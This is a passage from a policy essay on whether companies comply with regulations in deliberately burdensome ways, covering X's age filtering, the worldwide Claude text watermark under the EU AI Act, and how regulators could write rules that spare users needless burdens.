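Open Rights Group examined the penalties and Ofcom's guidance, and blamed both the Act and the regulator. Ofcom's own report gives good support for this. The Act requires age checks only on platforms that allow the most serious category of material, which covers pornography and content promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. But Ofcom's code also recommends them for riskier platforms that allow a second category, which includes content encouraging violence. Petley was therefore right about the Act, but a nervous lawyer reading the code could still have put war footage behind an age check. Open Rights Group notes that the second category even covers serious violence to imaginary creatures, and one of the posts X restricted showed Goya's painting of Saturn eating his son.

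Penalties for blocking too much were less of a threat. Ofcom warned that it could fine platforms for breaching the Act's free-speech duties, but the Free Speech Union reported in February 2026 that 56 members of the House of Lords had complained that key free-speech protections were still not in force (Free Speech Union, 2026). In 2023, Gilbert and Ross Anderson had predicted that legal duties would make platforms police posts too heavily, but thought the duties were worth having anyway.

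A vague rule can lead a cautious company to block too much, but a hostile company can also use it as an excuse to do so in protest. The case against X is stronger than the case against Reddit, because X blamed the law in its notice and apparently gave users no way to get past the block, and its owner was attacking the Act. Even so, a crude filter finished in a hurry would explain the known facts about as well as a protest would, and there is no public evidence that anyone at X wanted the filter to block too much.

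Ofcom could find out more. In December 2025 it used its legal powers to question 32 services about the design, effectiveness and cost of their age checks. It can fine companies that don't answer information requests on time, and it has fined one pornography site £30,000 for this. But its report concentrates on whether the checks catch children, and doesn't name the companies when discussing their answers. To test the suspicion about X, Ofcom would need to ask who set the filter's threshold, how many lawful posts the filter caught in testing before 25 July, and whether anyone had proposed a narrower one.

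## Was the watermark in Claude's text a case of strategic compliance?

The watermark was probably not a case of strategic compliance, although Anthropic marked more text than the law required. In August 2026 the company announced that new Claude models would put an invisible watermark in their text for users worldwide, and it gave the EU's AI Act as the reason. Some customers said they were cancelling their subscriptions. In October OpenAI announced a narrower way to comply, a text watermark that would be off by default outside the EU.

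Otherwise, Anthropic behaved quite differently from how X did under Britain's Online Safety Act. It told users that the mark would not harm them, and it admitted that it applied the mark outside Europe because of its own technical limits.

### From the code of practice to the announcement

The AI Act lets providers choose how they mark generated text. The Commission published a voluntary code of practice with the details and opened it for signature on 10 June 2026, according to Aesop Academy (2026). One part of the code is for companies that provide generative AI. Another is for organisations that use it and must label some of the results for readers, which they do with icons from the EU's AI Office, as the media standards body IPTC explains.

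Anthropic signed the code in July. The code had about 190 signatories, and GeekWire reported that 82 of them, including Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral, signed the section on marking. Many of the others presumably use AI systems but don't provide them.

PPC Land reported that Anthropic set out its plans on 10 August by updating a help page, and the company confirmed them the next day. In *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic committed to marking the output of every model launched in the EU from 2 August, wherever in the world people used the model. The company didn't explain how the mark worked until 14 August, when it did so in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026).

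On 14 August, Anthropic was still writing about what "future Claude models" would do, and it promised to add the watermark to older models over the following months. Many of the people who cancelled that week had therefore probably never received marked text from Claude. However, The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide as EU transparency rules* reported that Anthropic had "begun attaching" marks to text and images, and Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, dated the start to 2 August.

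By 3 December, Anthropic had listed 19 models that marked their text, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. The legal deadline for older systems had passed the day before. These systems included most of the chatbots and image generators that people had used over the summer, according to *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026). Anthropic's list has no start dates, so it doesn't show when each older model began marking its text.

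### How the mark gets into the text

A language model writes roughly one word at a time. At each step it gives every candidate word a probability, and if several would do, a random number settles which one it uses. In Anthropic's example, a sentence about cold weather could continue with "overcast" or "grey" without any real change in meaning. The watermark replaces the source of the random number:

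1. The software combines a secret key with the few words just before the gap.
2. From these it calculates a number that looks random but always comes out the same for the same key and the same words.
3. That number settles the choice between the suitable candidates.
4. Later, someone who has the key repeats the calculation along the whole text and checks how well the words fit the choices that the key would have produced.

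People who write without the key will sometimes match its word choices by chance. In an invented, simplified example, a passage has 40 places where two words are equally good. A human writer would match the key at about 20 of them, while a watermarked model would match it at all 40. A human writer would match all 40 in about one in a trillion passages. If the passage had only five such places, one human writer in 32 would match the key at all of them, so a match in a short text is weak evidence of a watermark.

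The watermark key has no effect where only one word is right. After "2 + 2 =", the model has to write "4" whatever the key is. Anthropic says that factual passages and code therefore carry less of the watermark than other writing.

The technique is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. Anthropic traces the general approach to a 2022 proposal by Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist formerly at OpenAI. The day before Anthropic published its explanation, Stan described a different method, in which a key divides the candidate words into two groups and the model favours one of them. Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) also describes a model that slightly favours certain words.

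The difference matters for style, because a model that favours one group of words will sometimes pass over a better word in the other group. With Anthropic's method, the model picks "overcast" in some sentences and "grey" in others, as it would without the watermark. The researcher Sebastian Raschka describes the method as biased towards the candidates that the key scores highly, but the scores change whenever the preceding words change, so the bias doesn't keep favouring the same word.

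### Proofreading

The duty to mark text doesn't apply when an AI system only assists with standard editing, and Stan notes that the Commission's own example is correcting grammar. Anthropic builds its watermark into the model, which generates a proofread letter the same way it generates a new one. Stan therefore argues that the mark applies to "exactly the content the law was written to leave alone", and quotes Ars Technica's description of the approach as "nuke it from orbit". Anthropic's help page encouraged this reading by warning that text could carry a mark even if Claude had only proofread, translated or summarised it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) listed this as one of the mark's two main limitations.

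For simple proofreading, though, the problem is probably small. When Claude copies a sentence and corrects a comma, the original determines nearly every word, so the watermark key can affect almost none of them. If Claude changes 15 words in a 1,000-word letter, only those 15 can carry any of the pattern, and some of them will be corrections with only one right answer. Anthropic says the watermark might not be detectable with so few changes.

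The watermark is a bigger problem for heavier editing. Someone who writes in a second language may ask Claude to make an essay read naturally, and Claude may replace half the words but keep the whole argument. A detector could then find the watermark even though the ideas are the writer's own. CEPA makes a similar point, citing a British Council estimate that people who use English as an additional language outnumber native speakers by about four to one. Rewriting half an essay may not count as standard editing, so the law may not exempt this case anyway. A translation carries the mark throughout, because Claude chooses every word.

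Anthropic could in theory follow the exemption more closely by turning the watermark off whenever a user asked for proofreading. It would then need a reliable way to recognise such requests, and people who wanted unmarked text for other purposes would have a reason to disguise their requests as proofreading. A company that marks everything avoids these problems, but it also marks some text the law doesn't cover.

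### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Anthropic said on 14 August that it was marking text globally because it didn't yet have a "durable way to scope it by region". The mark comes with the model, so it also appears in text that customers generate through Anthropic's API or through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Users can't turn it off, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg points out.

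OpenAI announced its plan on 5 October in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. Over the following weeks, ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would start marking text for eligible users in the EU on every subscription plan. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company didn't say what makes a user's text eligible. API customers worldwide could turn the mark on for some models, but it would be off by default. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports the same split between the EU and the rest of the world.

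| Company | Text marked by default | Text from the API | Who can check for the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Worldwide, from 19 listed models | Marked, with no way to turn it off | Eligible organisations and selected businesses |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex, for eligible users in the EU | Marked only if the customer chooses it | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
| Google | Apparently Gemini's, since before the August dispute | Unclear | Unclear |

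Google invented the technique long before Anthropic adopted it, and tested it by marking some of Gemini's answers to real users. Techdirt wrote in August that Google appeared to have been doing something similar with Gemini's output. If so, many of the people who objected to Claude's watermark could have been reading marked text from Google for some time without noticing. It is less clear how widely Google applies the mark, so it is hard to use Google as evidence for or against Anthropic's choice to mark text worldwide.

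OpenAI's plan weakens Anthropic's explanation but doesn't refute it. A company usually has some idea where the users of its own app live, so it can mark text for users in France but not in Canada. It knows much less about who reads text from the API. If an American firm used Claude to write product descriptions for German shoppers, Anthropic would see only the firm. OpenAI dealt with this by letting API customers decide how the mark "fits their transparency obligations", and Anthropic could have done the same.

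The two arrangements suit different customers. A European company that builds a product on Claude gets marked text without doing anything, which should help it with its own duties under the Act. An American company with no European customers would probably prefer OpenAI's arrangement. OpenAI's arrangement also leaves more machine-written text unmarked, since some API customers who should turn marking on will forget or won't bother.

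OpenAI does not oppose marking AI output in general. It has attached signed metadata to images since 2024, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), and it added invisible watermarks to images in May 2026 and to audio in July. Anyone can use its tool to check for these marks. It treats text more cautiously because people can easily rewrite or translate it, and it said that a regional launch would give it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback".

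### Who was angry, and with whom?

Business Insider reported on 14 August that Claude users were cancelling paid subscriptions over the watermark. The protest amounted to dozens of posts. Gizmodo reported that some users admitted they didn't want clients or teachers to detect AI in work a person was supposed to have done, and that some also cited an unrelated newspaper article about the family of Anthropic's chief executive as a reason for leaving.

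Anthropic told Business Insider that it had seen no increase in cancellations since the announcement. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody outside it can check the claim, but Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* also reported that there was no known evidence that Anthropic was losing many customers over the watermark.

Anthropic had also told its users that watermarking wouldn't be specific to Claude, because other large developers had signed the same code. Customers who believed this had less reason to leave. The claim turned out to be only partly true for Americans, who since October have been able to switch to ChatGPT and get unmarked text by default.

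Some critics blamed Anthropic. John Gruber, the blogger who had attacked the EU's policy over Siri AI, complained in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic Posts ‘How Claude Marks AI-Generated Content’ Without Explaining How Claude Marks* (2026) that the company had not explained its method. He guessed that Claude would insert invisible characters into its text, which would cause trouble when people pasted it elsewhere. A few days later, he acknowledged in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) that he had guessed wrong, but the real method seemed no better to him, because he objects to a program choosing words to hide a signal in them.

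Mike Masnick, who founded Techdirt, mostly blamed the EU. He thought the Act was aimed at the overhyped threat of deepfakes and gave people who hate all uses of AI a way to denounce anyone who uses it. Masnick uses AI to review drafts but not to write them, and he worries that a watermark reduces such differences to a yes or a no. He had little sympathy for people who were upset because they could no longer cheat. He thought Anthropic had gone further than the law seemed to require, but for more understandable reasons than some critics acknowledged.

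Some of the press blamed the law more simply. The headline of Euronews' *EU rules force Anthropic to expose AI writing worldwide* (2026) is wrong about "worldwide", since the EU doesn't require Anthropic to mark text in Brazil or Japan. *It's getting harder to prove you're human* (Centers, 2026), a commentary published on the American conservative site Blaze Media, presented the watermark as another case of regulations "smothering what's left of us". Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency*, however, welcomed the move towards transparency while warning that it carried a risk.

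Although users can't see the watermark, it did produce some resentment of the EU, part of it based on the mistaken belief that the law required marking everywhere. The Euronews headline would have suited a company that wanted to discredit the Act. But Anthropic published its own reason for marking text worldwide within days, and much of the anger was aimed at Anthropic.

### Does the mark make the writing worse?

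If the watermark made Claude's writing worse, it would be harming users. Some critics argued that any watermark must make writing worse by definition, because it influences the choice of words. Kalina Bontcheva, a Sheffield professor and one of the code's co-chairs, replied that only very short texts get worse. The drafters had discussed a threshold with the major providers and set it at 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Dino Pedreschi, another co-chair, agreed, and a Commission spokesperson also denied that the rules made AI writing worse, according to a Euractiv report that Uuk summarises.

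The main evidence comes from Google, which compared users' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked Gemini answers, almost 20 million in total according to CEPA. It found no statistically significant difference in how often people gave a thumbs up or thumbs down. In a separate study, people who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality either. Anthropic says its internal tests of Claude's content, creativity and readability had the same result.

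Google, Anthropic and the people who drafted the code all have reasons to defend watermarking. Most people who press a thumbs-up button are probably judging whether the answer helped them, so the test could miss a slightly duller adjective that would bother a professional writer. Still, a loss of quality that doesn't show up in millions of ratings is a small burden compared with a full-screen notice or an unavailable assistant. Anthropic also says the mark adds no tokens, doesn't raise the price and has a negligible effect on speed.

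### How well detection works

A watermark that nobody can detect would leave users with the drawbacks of the rule and none of its benefit. Rijo summarises the figures OpenAI has published for its own watermark, textGrain. When set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages about psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages. It did much worse on mathematics, where the model has less choice of words. Changing a quarter of the words cut detection to 17%. A developer has also released a tool meant to remove Claude's watermark, according to the research centre CREATe.

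False accusations could hurt honest users most. Suppose a university checks 1,000 short essays, of which AI wrote 100. At OpenAI's detection rates, the detector would catch 80 of those and wrongly flag 9 of the 900 written by humans, so about one in ten flagged students would be innocent. If AI had written only 20 of the essays, the detector would catch 16 and wrongly flag about 10, so more than a third of the flagged students would be innocent. Anthropic's two documents don't include detection rates for Claude.

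For now, few people can run such a check. OpenAI kept its text detector off the public web because it might miss marks or raise false alarms. Anthropic said in August that it would soon offer a detection service, but in early December the service was still in private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organisations. Anthropic's tool for checking file metadata is free to everyone.

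*Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026) quotes Aaronson as "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective way to detect marked text. Ball calls this "Machine-Only Transparency", because a company can fully comply with the rule while someone who receives a marked picture from a friend learns nothing from the mark. Ball's complaint is close to an accusation of cosmetic compliance. The remedy would be a better detector, which means asking more of the rule rather than repealing it.

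Others doubt that the rule can ever work for text. Strejc, in *Nevymahatelné nařízení EU* ("An unenforceable EU regulation"), argues that changing a few words defeats the marks. That claim is too strong for light editing, which Anthropic says probably won't remove its watermark completely, but Strejc seems right about heavier rewriting, given OpenAI's 17% figure. Such doubts predate the dispute over Claude. Soon after the Act's adoption, Lisinska and Castro (2024) argued in *The AI Act’s AI Watermarking Requirement Is a Misstep in the Quest* that watermarking might be neither feasible nor effective for some kinds of media.

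### What the tests of motive suggest

The reason to suspect strategic compliance is how widely Anthropic applies the watermark. It marks text in countries where the Act doesn't apply, and it can mark edited text that the Act exempts. OpenAI's plan suggests that a lighter design was available, at least for Claude's own apps, although no regulator has yet ruled whether OpenAI's version is enough. In August, Anthropic promised to keep evaluating other approaches, and on 3 December its help page still described the mark as worldwide.

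Companies often extend a rule to other countries to save money, but in this case annoying people outside the EU could also have had a political use. The Trump administration had already threatened tariffs over the EU's digital rules, and American users who resented an EU watermark might have encouraged the administration. A worldwide watermark would have been a sensible way for Anthropic to stir up that kind of pressure, though there is no public sign that it tried to.

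Anthropic's messages to users are the best evidence that the watermark wasn't strategic compliance. In its explanation of 14 August, Anthropic mostly argued that nobody would notice the change. A company that wanted to turn its customers against the law would have had no reason to tell them that the mark was harmless, cost nothing and couldn't identify them. It could have said that EU law required the mark everywhere, and some readers would have believed it. Anthropic first announced the mark on a help page, which Barnes & Thornburg took as a sign that this was simply compliance. Such a quiet start is hard to reconcile with a tactic that depends on publicity.

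OpenAI was, if anything, less enthusiastic about the rule. When it introduced its plan, it described text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations". That seems a fair description of its test results. The criticism doesn't make OpenAI's compliance strategic either, because OpenAI chose the version fewer users would encounter.

Signing the voluntary code is weak evidence that a company supported the marking duty. A company that hated the duty would be unlikely to volunteer, but signing is also a recognised way to show compliance, and 82 organisations signed. We therefore can't tell from a signature whether a company supported the rule or disliked it and wanted legal certainty.

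Anthropic also had little to gain from a repeal of Article 50. Marking costs it almost nothing per answer, so the main benefit would be winning back customers who dislike the mark, and Anthropic said it hadn't lost an unusual number of them. It could have got much the same benefit sooner, without changing any law, by limiting the mark to Europe. Anthropic didn't ask lawmakers to repeal or weaken Article 50 in either of its two documents.

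The timing doesn't suit a campaign against the marking duty either. The EU had finished amending the AI Act six weeks before Anthropic's announcement, so a developer hoping to use customers' anger to remove the duty would have had a better chance in the spring. The transition period for older systems then ended on schedule, with the duty still in place.

A simpler explanation for all of this is that Anthropic over-complied because it was convenient. It needed a mark ready for any new model it launched after 2 August, and building one into the model for everybody was easier than working out who was in Europe. That excuse is weaker now than it was in August, since OpenAI has announced a way to limit the mark in its own apps. But Anthropic has little reason to hurry to replace a worldwide watermark if it isn't losing customers over it.

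## Which rules keep the burden away from users?

Users can't see Claude's watermark, so it could offend them but couldn't slow them down. Lawmakers can try to write other duties that give companies just as little opportunity to annoy users. A burden pays a company only if q × B > c + f, where q is the amount by which the burden raises the chance of repeal, c is the lost revenue and f is the expected penalty. Most of these designs lower q. Others raise c or f, so that a more burdensome way of complying costs the company more than a lighter one.

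### Duties owed to regulators

If a company owes a duty only to a regulator, users never encounter it and q is close to zero. Much of the law on frontier models already works this way, because the reports it requires go to officials. None of the best-known campaigns against a law, from Uber's "de Blasio" option to Seattle's delivery fees, was about this kind of paperwork. This only weakly supports the design, because the paperwork may have cost companies too little to be worth fighting.

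Some duties have to be visible to users, such as those meant to stop people from mistaking a chatbot for a person. Even when users can't see a duty, a company can still blame it for a late launch or a higher price.

A more serious objection is that duties users can't see win no public support. Drivers and voters in Seattle could see what the pay law did for workers, and most voters polled opposed cutting it. But if a legislature abolished a duty to document AI models, few people would know what they had lost. Companies lobbied to delay the AI Act's high-risk duties without involving their users, and the EU postponed most of those duties by sixteen months. Making a duty less visible to users may therefore protect it from strategic compliance but leave it more exposed to lobbying.

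Hidden duties are also harder for outsiders to check. *PrivAudit* (2026) audited privacy on 1,000 popular websites under California law. Of the sites that said they didn't sell personal data, 43.6% set other companies' targeting cookies on a visitor's first visit. These cookies don't prove that a site sold data, but outsiders could notice the possible conflict because both the promise and the cookies were public. If the sites had made the promise in a confidential filing, only the regulator could have compared the two.

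A public register would solve part of this problem. Companies would file their documents in one official place, where researchers and journalists could read them, and other people wouldn't have to dismiss any notices. The law should name the place, since AIAL had great trouble finding the training summaries required by the AI Act on companies' own sites.

### One standard notice

If the law fixes a notice's wording, size and frequency, a company can't turn a line of text into a full-screen warning or add "Required by EU law" at the top. If people still find the notice annoying, they can fairly blame the lawmakers who designed it.

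The EU has built part of such a standard. In June 2026 the Commission published free icons for AI content, which PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline* (2026) describes. The set has a basic icon, one for content made entirely by AI, and one for human work that AI has partly changed. The icon must be visible when someone first sees the content and must stay on it when it is reshared or downloaded. In the Commission's user tests, the basic icon did better on every measure when it appeared with a word such as "modified".

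But the icon is optional, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Organisations that sign the code's labelling section must use the icon or an equivalent, according to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*. Everyone else may choose another clear label, as the Slovenian communications regulator, AKOS, explains in *Nabor ikon v slovenskem jeziku za označevanje vsebin, ustvarjenih z UI* ("A set of icons in Slovenian for labelling AI-made content"). The law firm Bird & Bird, cited by PPC Land, warns that several contractors working for one brand could each apply a different lawful label.

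The icons also cover only deepfakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest. For chatbots, the European Commission recommends standard labels but leaves the technique to the provider. The placement rules are mostly meant to ensure that people see the icon. They stop a publisher from hiding it in a footer, but presumably not from covering half a photograph with it to annoy readers. To prevent that, the standard would need a maximum size as well as a minimum.

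A fixed design can become outdated. An icon is useless to someone talking to a voice assistant, and an AI agent that emails a stranger needs another form of notice. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years, but products can change every month. Fixed wording can also have side effects. Bird & Bird points out that the word "generated" may imply that a work has no human author, which could weaken its copyright protection. The code requires only the letters "AI", so an illustrator who used AI for part of a picture doesn't have to call the whole picture generated.

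A standard based on today's chat windows would also suit the companies that already have them. A newcomer whose product has no screen would have to ask for an exception. Large developers can also send more people to the meetings where officials draft the next version. But a small company that can download a free notice doesn't need to pay a lawyer to design one.

### A choice made once

Software can spare people repeated notices by remembering their answer and passing it on. California's privacy law gives people a right to stop companies from selling their data, and many sites have to offer a link for this. *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals* (2026), a presentation by Zimmeck, Goldberg and colleagues to the state's privacy regulator, includes a study of where sites put that link. Most put it at the bottom of the page, and 40% of the links had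 too little contrast to meet a common accessibility standard. If the browser sends the request itself, people don't have to find the link or work through a confusing banner.

Browsers have offered two signals of this kind, Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control, which work in much the same way. Someone turns on a setting, and the browser then sends a short message to every website it visits. The two signals differ mainly in what the law requires websites to do with the message.

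Under California's older online privacy law, a site that tracks people must disclose how it responds to Do Not Track. It can comply by writing in its privacy policy that it ignores the signal. California's newer rules require a business to treat a Global Privacy Control signal as a valid request to stop selling or sharing the person's data. *The Need for a (Research) Sandstorm through the Privacy Sandbox* (2025) counted four states where respecting this signal is a legal duty: California, Colorado, Connecticut and New Jersey. California has brought cases over the signal against Sephora, Healthline, Tractor Supply, Disney and PlayOn Sports.

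Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, which campaigns for privacy laws, says in *Stronger Privacy for Californians* that Do Not Track was largely ineffective because companies had no duty to obey it. The group calls this "not a failure of implementation, but of regulation".

Global Privacy Control has worked better, but still not well. In *One String to Rule Them All*, Aziz and Wilson (2026) sent a crawler to 7,896 popular websites from California in late 2025. About a fifth of the sites they reached recorded visitors' choices in one of two standard formats that advertisers' software can read. With Global Privacy Control turned on, 47% of the 1,092 sites using the newer format recorded an opt-out, compared with 15% when other researchers measured it in April 2024. The rate for the older format was also 47%, but earlier studies had found rates from 12.5% to 50%, so it is less clear that those sites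 had improved.

After that, the choice was often not passed on. Before the researchers opted out of anything, 82.7% of advertisers received no record in either format. After the researchers opted out, through the browser signal or other means, only 5 to 7% of the sites stopped loading all tracking pixels (tiny invisible images that report a visit), while 57 to 64% loaded fewer. Some of the remaining tracking may have been legal, because a site can keep sending data to a company that has agreed by contract not to use it for its own purposes, but those contracts aren't public.

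So legal backing probably helped, but it didn't get most sites to comply. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of legal backing, since the signals come from different periods and Global Privacy Control makes a narrower request. A signal lowers q, so a company can no longer annoy people into opposing the rule, but the company can still ignore the rule unless f is large enough.

Few people have used the signal so far. *California mandates Global Privacy Control in all browsers by 2027*, by Sourcepoint, which sells consent software and so is in a good position to know, reports that the signal has barely changed opt-out rates for most businesses, partly because Chrome, Safari and Edge chose not to support it. Chrome and Safari alone have 80 to 85% of the browser market, according to TrueVault's *New CA Law Mandates Support for Opt-Out Signals*. Their users had to switch browsers or install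 an extension, for which CalPrivacy's *California's Opt Me Out Act* (2026) gives step-by-step instructions. Those who did got a weaker result than people who opted out through a site's own consent software, because that software was better at passing their choice on to advertisers.

The same idea could spare people repeated age checks. Apple already lets verified British adults into Pornhub without a separate check, and a chatbot could accept a similar signal from a phone. The phone's maker would then decide who counted as an adult across thousands of services, so its mistakes would be hard to escape.

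### Duties on a few suppliers

From 1 January 2027, California will require every browser to have an easy-to-find setting for sending the opt-out signal. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in October 2025 after vetoing a similar bill the year before over its technical feasibility, according to EPIC's *California Enacts Privacy Law Allowing Residents to Protect Their Personal Data Online* (2025). A regulator can deal with a handful of browser makers much more easily than with every website. One supporter expects the law to have a national effect, according to The Markup's *Why a new California law could change the way all Americans browse* (2025).

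Consent software offers a similar opportunity. Nouwens and colleagues found in 2025 that a site's consent platform predicted its compliance far better than official guidance did, and the British regulator had some success in getting platforms to change their defaults. Aziz and Wilson found OneTrust on 1,316 of the sites they visited and its nearest rival, Cookiebot, on only 77, so a better default at OneTrust could improve more than a thousand popular sites. After someone opted out, Cookiebot cut advertisers' cookies most effectively, while Didomi didn't seem to restrict them at all.

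A duty on suppliers works by making the notice that burdens users less the easier one for businesses to use. A small shop that installs a compliant notice would have to spend time or money to make it worse, which would discourage it just as losing customers would. For AI, the suppliers would be the companies whose models other businesses build on. The Commission has encouraged them to build marking into their models to help those businesses comply, according to William Fry's *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations*. They could also supply a ready-made chatbot notice.

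The weakness of a supplier duty is that the supplier may have its own reasons to dislike the rule. Google makes Chrome but also sells advertising, and it didn't adopt the opt-out signal voluntarily. A large AI developer with an interest in repeal could put a heavy notice into its standard software and annoy the customers of thousands of other companies, most of whom wouldn't know where the notice came from. So the duty should specify the light default. The duty also does little about the largest developers' own chatbots, since those companies design their own screens.

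Responsibility can also go unmet when it is split between supplier and customer. BCLP's *How the California Opt Me Out Act Will Impact the Adtech Ecosystem* concludes from the immunity provision in California's browser law that only website operators must honour the opt-out signal. If half of them ignore it, the setting will disappoint users even if every browser implements it perfectly.

### Capping the harm and the burden

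Lawmakers could instead limit the results and let companies choose the method. For example, a law on age checks might say that a chatbot may treat no more than 5% of minors as adults, and no more than 2% of adults as minors. Companies could use any technology, so the law wouldn't become outdated as quickly as one that required a particular interface. But a company that blocked too many adults, whether through carelessness or to make a point, would face a fine. The 2% cap therefore raises f for the behaviour that strategic compliance requires.

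Companies have to be able to meet both caps at once. The age estimator in the earlier invented example, which gets 5% of adults and 10% of teenagers wrong, would break both. Making it more lenient would wrongly block fewer adults but let through more teenagers. If no available method could meet both caps, a company that left the market would have a good excuse.

Regulators would also have to measure the errors, and a service that doesn't know its users' ages can't count its own mistakes. A regulator could hire adults to try the service. If it wrongly blocked 20 out of 1,000 of them, the estimate would be 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3% to 3.1%. With 10,000 testers, the range would narrow to between 1.7% and 2.3%. A regulator might be able to afford that many testers for a few large chatbots, but not for every small one.

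Privacy researchers have had trouble measuring something simpler, how websites handle opt-outs. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) followed 25,000 top websites for a year, relying partly on one of the standard records of visitors' choices. It describes that record as "an imperfect reflection of actual website behavior", and sites that don't use the format are missing from those data. Outcome targets would work better if the law also gave regulators test accounts and access to companies' error logs.

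A low average can also hide a heavy burden on one group. If people aged 18 to 20 made up 5% of adult users, a service could block a fifth of them and still use only half of its 2% allowance. A separate cap for each age group would prevent this, but it would need many more testers. The rule also has to define blocking. Otherwise a company could demand a passport from every adult, let them all in afterwards, and report that it had blocked nobody.

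### Rewriting "inform users clearly"

Consider a law that says only this: "Providers must inform users clearly that they are interacting with an AI system." A full-screen notice before every answer complies. It is arguably the clearest notice anyone could devise. A replacement could read:

1. At the start of each session, the provider must show the words "You are chatting with an AI" beside the text box, in the same size and colour as the chatbot's answers.
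2. The notice must contain no other words.
3. The notice must not cover other content, delay an answer or require the user to do anything.
4. The provider must not repeat the notice during a session.

The new wording would make the full-screen notice illegal on several grounds. The notice covers the conversation, makes the user press a button and appears before every answer, and its label, "Required by EU law", breaks the second clause. Someone who gets 20 answers a day and takes three seconds to dismiss each notice would save a minute a day.

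But a company that wanted to annoy people would look for gaps in the new text, and so would one that wanted to hide the notice:

| Gap | How a company could use it | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| "Session" has no definition | End the session after every answer, so that the notice keeps returning | A session ends only after an hour without use |
| The limits apply only to "the notice" | Show a full-screen "AI safety reminder" as well | Apply the limits to any message whose main purpose is to say that the user is dealing with an AI |
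| Voice assistants and agents have no text box | Give no notice, or read out a long statement | One short spoken sentence, or one line at the top of an email |
| The colour matches the answers | Make both pale grey on white | Set a minimum contrast |
| Some users need reminders | Classify every conversation as risky | The regulator lists the risky uses and sets a maximum number of reminders |

The last gap is the hardest to close. The European Commission expects periodic reminders in riskier settings and wants a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks. A strict ban on repetition would prevent both, so the fourth clause needs an exception, which a company could try to apply too broadly. Capping how often reminders appear limits the damage. If a companion app may remind people no more than once every three hours, it gains very little by calling every conversation risky.

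Under any version of the clause, the company can still blame the law in an email or a blog post. But the clause makes that complaint less persuasive, because users can see that the law requires only one line of text.

The repairs turn one sentence into closer to a page, and McBarnet's warning about detailed rules applies to every added line. A line of text may also be so easy to ignore that it informs no one. Designers already mark AI features with small sparkle symbols, which Friedman considers inadequate (*New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling*, 2026). Before settling the wording, a regulator could show several versions to a few thousand people, ask them afterwards whether they had been talking to a machine, and choose the least intrusive version that nearly everyone understood.

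## Can a law forbid needlessly burdensome compliance?

A rule that fixes the wording and size of a chatbot's notice doesn't stop a company from requiring a passport for an age check or naming a fee after the law. Lawmakers could try to cover all of these by forbidding needlessly burdensome compliance. Such a ban could probably be used to make a company change a bad design. It would be hard to use it to punish a company for its motive, and in the United States it could hardly stop a company from truthfully telling customers what a law costs them.

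### Precise rules or broad principles?

A precise rule, such as "no more than one notice per session", is easier to work around than a broad principle, such as "do not burden users more than necessary", as the orphan subsidiary showed. McBarnet, who studied the problem with Christopher Whelan, gives another example. British employers pay national insurance contributions on salaries, so some financial firms began paying large bonuses in shares, which were exempt. Lawmakers extended the charge to payments in any commodity traded on a recognised exchange. The firms then switched to fine wine, which was not traded on any such exchange but which employees could still turn into cash at once.

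Principles are harder to get around than rules, but they tend to turn into rules. The British accounting standard FRS5 required companies to report the substance of their transactions, whatever their legal form. Developing it took nine years and four drafts because critics kept calling it vague and impractical. Companies wanted to know how it would apply to particular deals, so the regulators added detailed examples, and some companies treated the examples as new rules.

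Vague principles can also make companies cautious, as the British age checks suggested. *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) calls this a paradox, because principles are supposed to leave firms free to innovate. If a company with a vague duty to inform users "clearly" also had a vague duty not to burden them, its lawyers would have to worry about both informing people too little and bothering them too much. The company might then settle on a sensible middle, but only if it could tell where that was.

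Some writers dispute that principles make law less certain. Pinder (2005), in *The coherent principles approach to tax law design*, argues for the Australian Treasury's view that tax law written as principles can be more certain than detailed law, as well as simpler. The criminologist John Braithwaite argued in a 2002 article, *Rules and Principles*, that precise rules give more certainty about simple, stable matters, while principles give more about complex, changing ones in which a lot of money is at stake. Picciotto (2004), in *Constructing Compliance*, reports Braithwaite's proposal that tax law combine broad principles with detailed rules that serve as non-exhaustive examples.

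A chatbot's opening notice is simple enough for a precise rule. A general ban on needless burdens would have to cover products that don't exist yet, so it would work better as a principle with examples of such burdens, such as a screen that blocks every answer or a demand for a passport where an age estimate would do. A company couldn't then defend a new kind of obstacle by pointing out that it wasn't listed. Black also favours combining principles with rules, but thinks principles work only where regulators and companies trust each other. A company trying to discredit a law is unlikely to earn much trust.

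### What tax law shows about punishing a purpose

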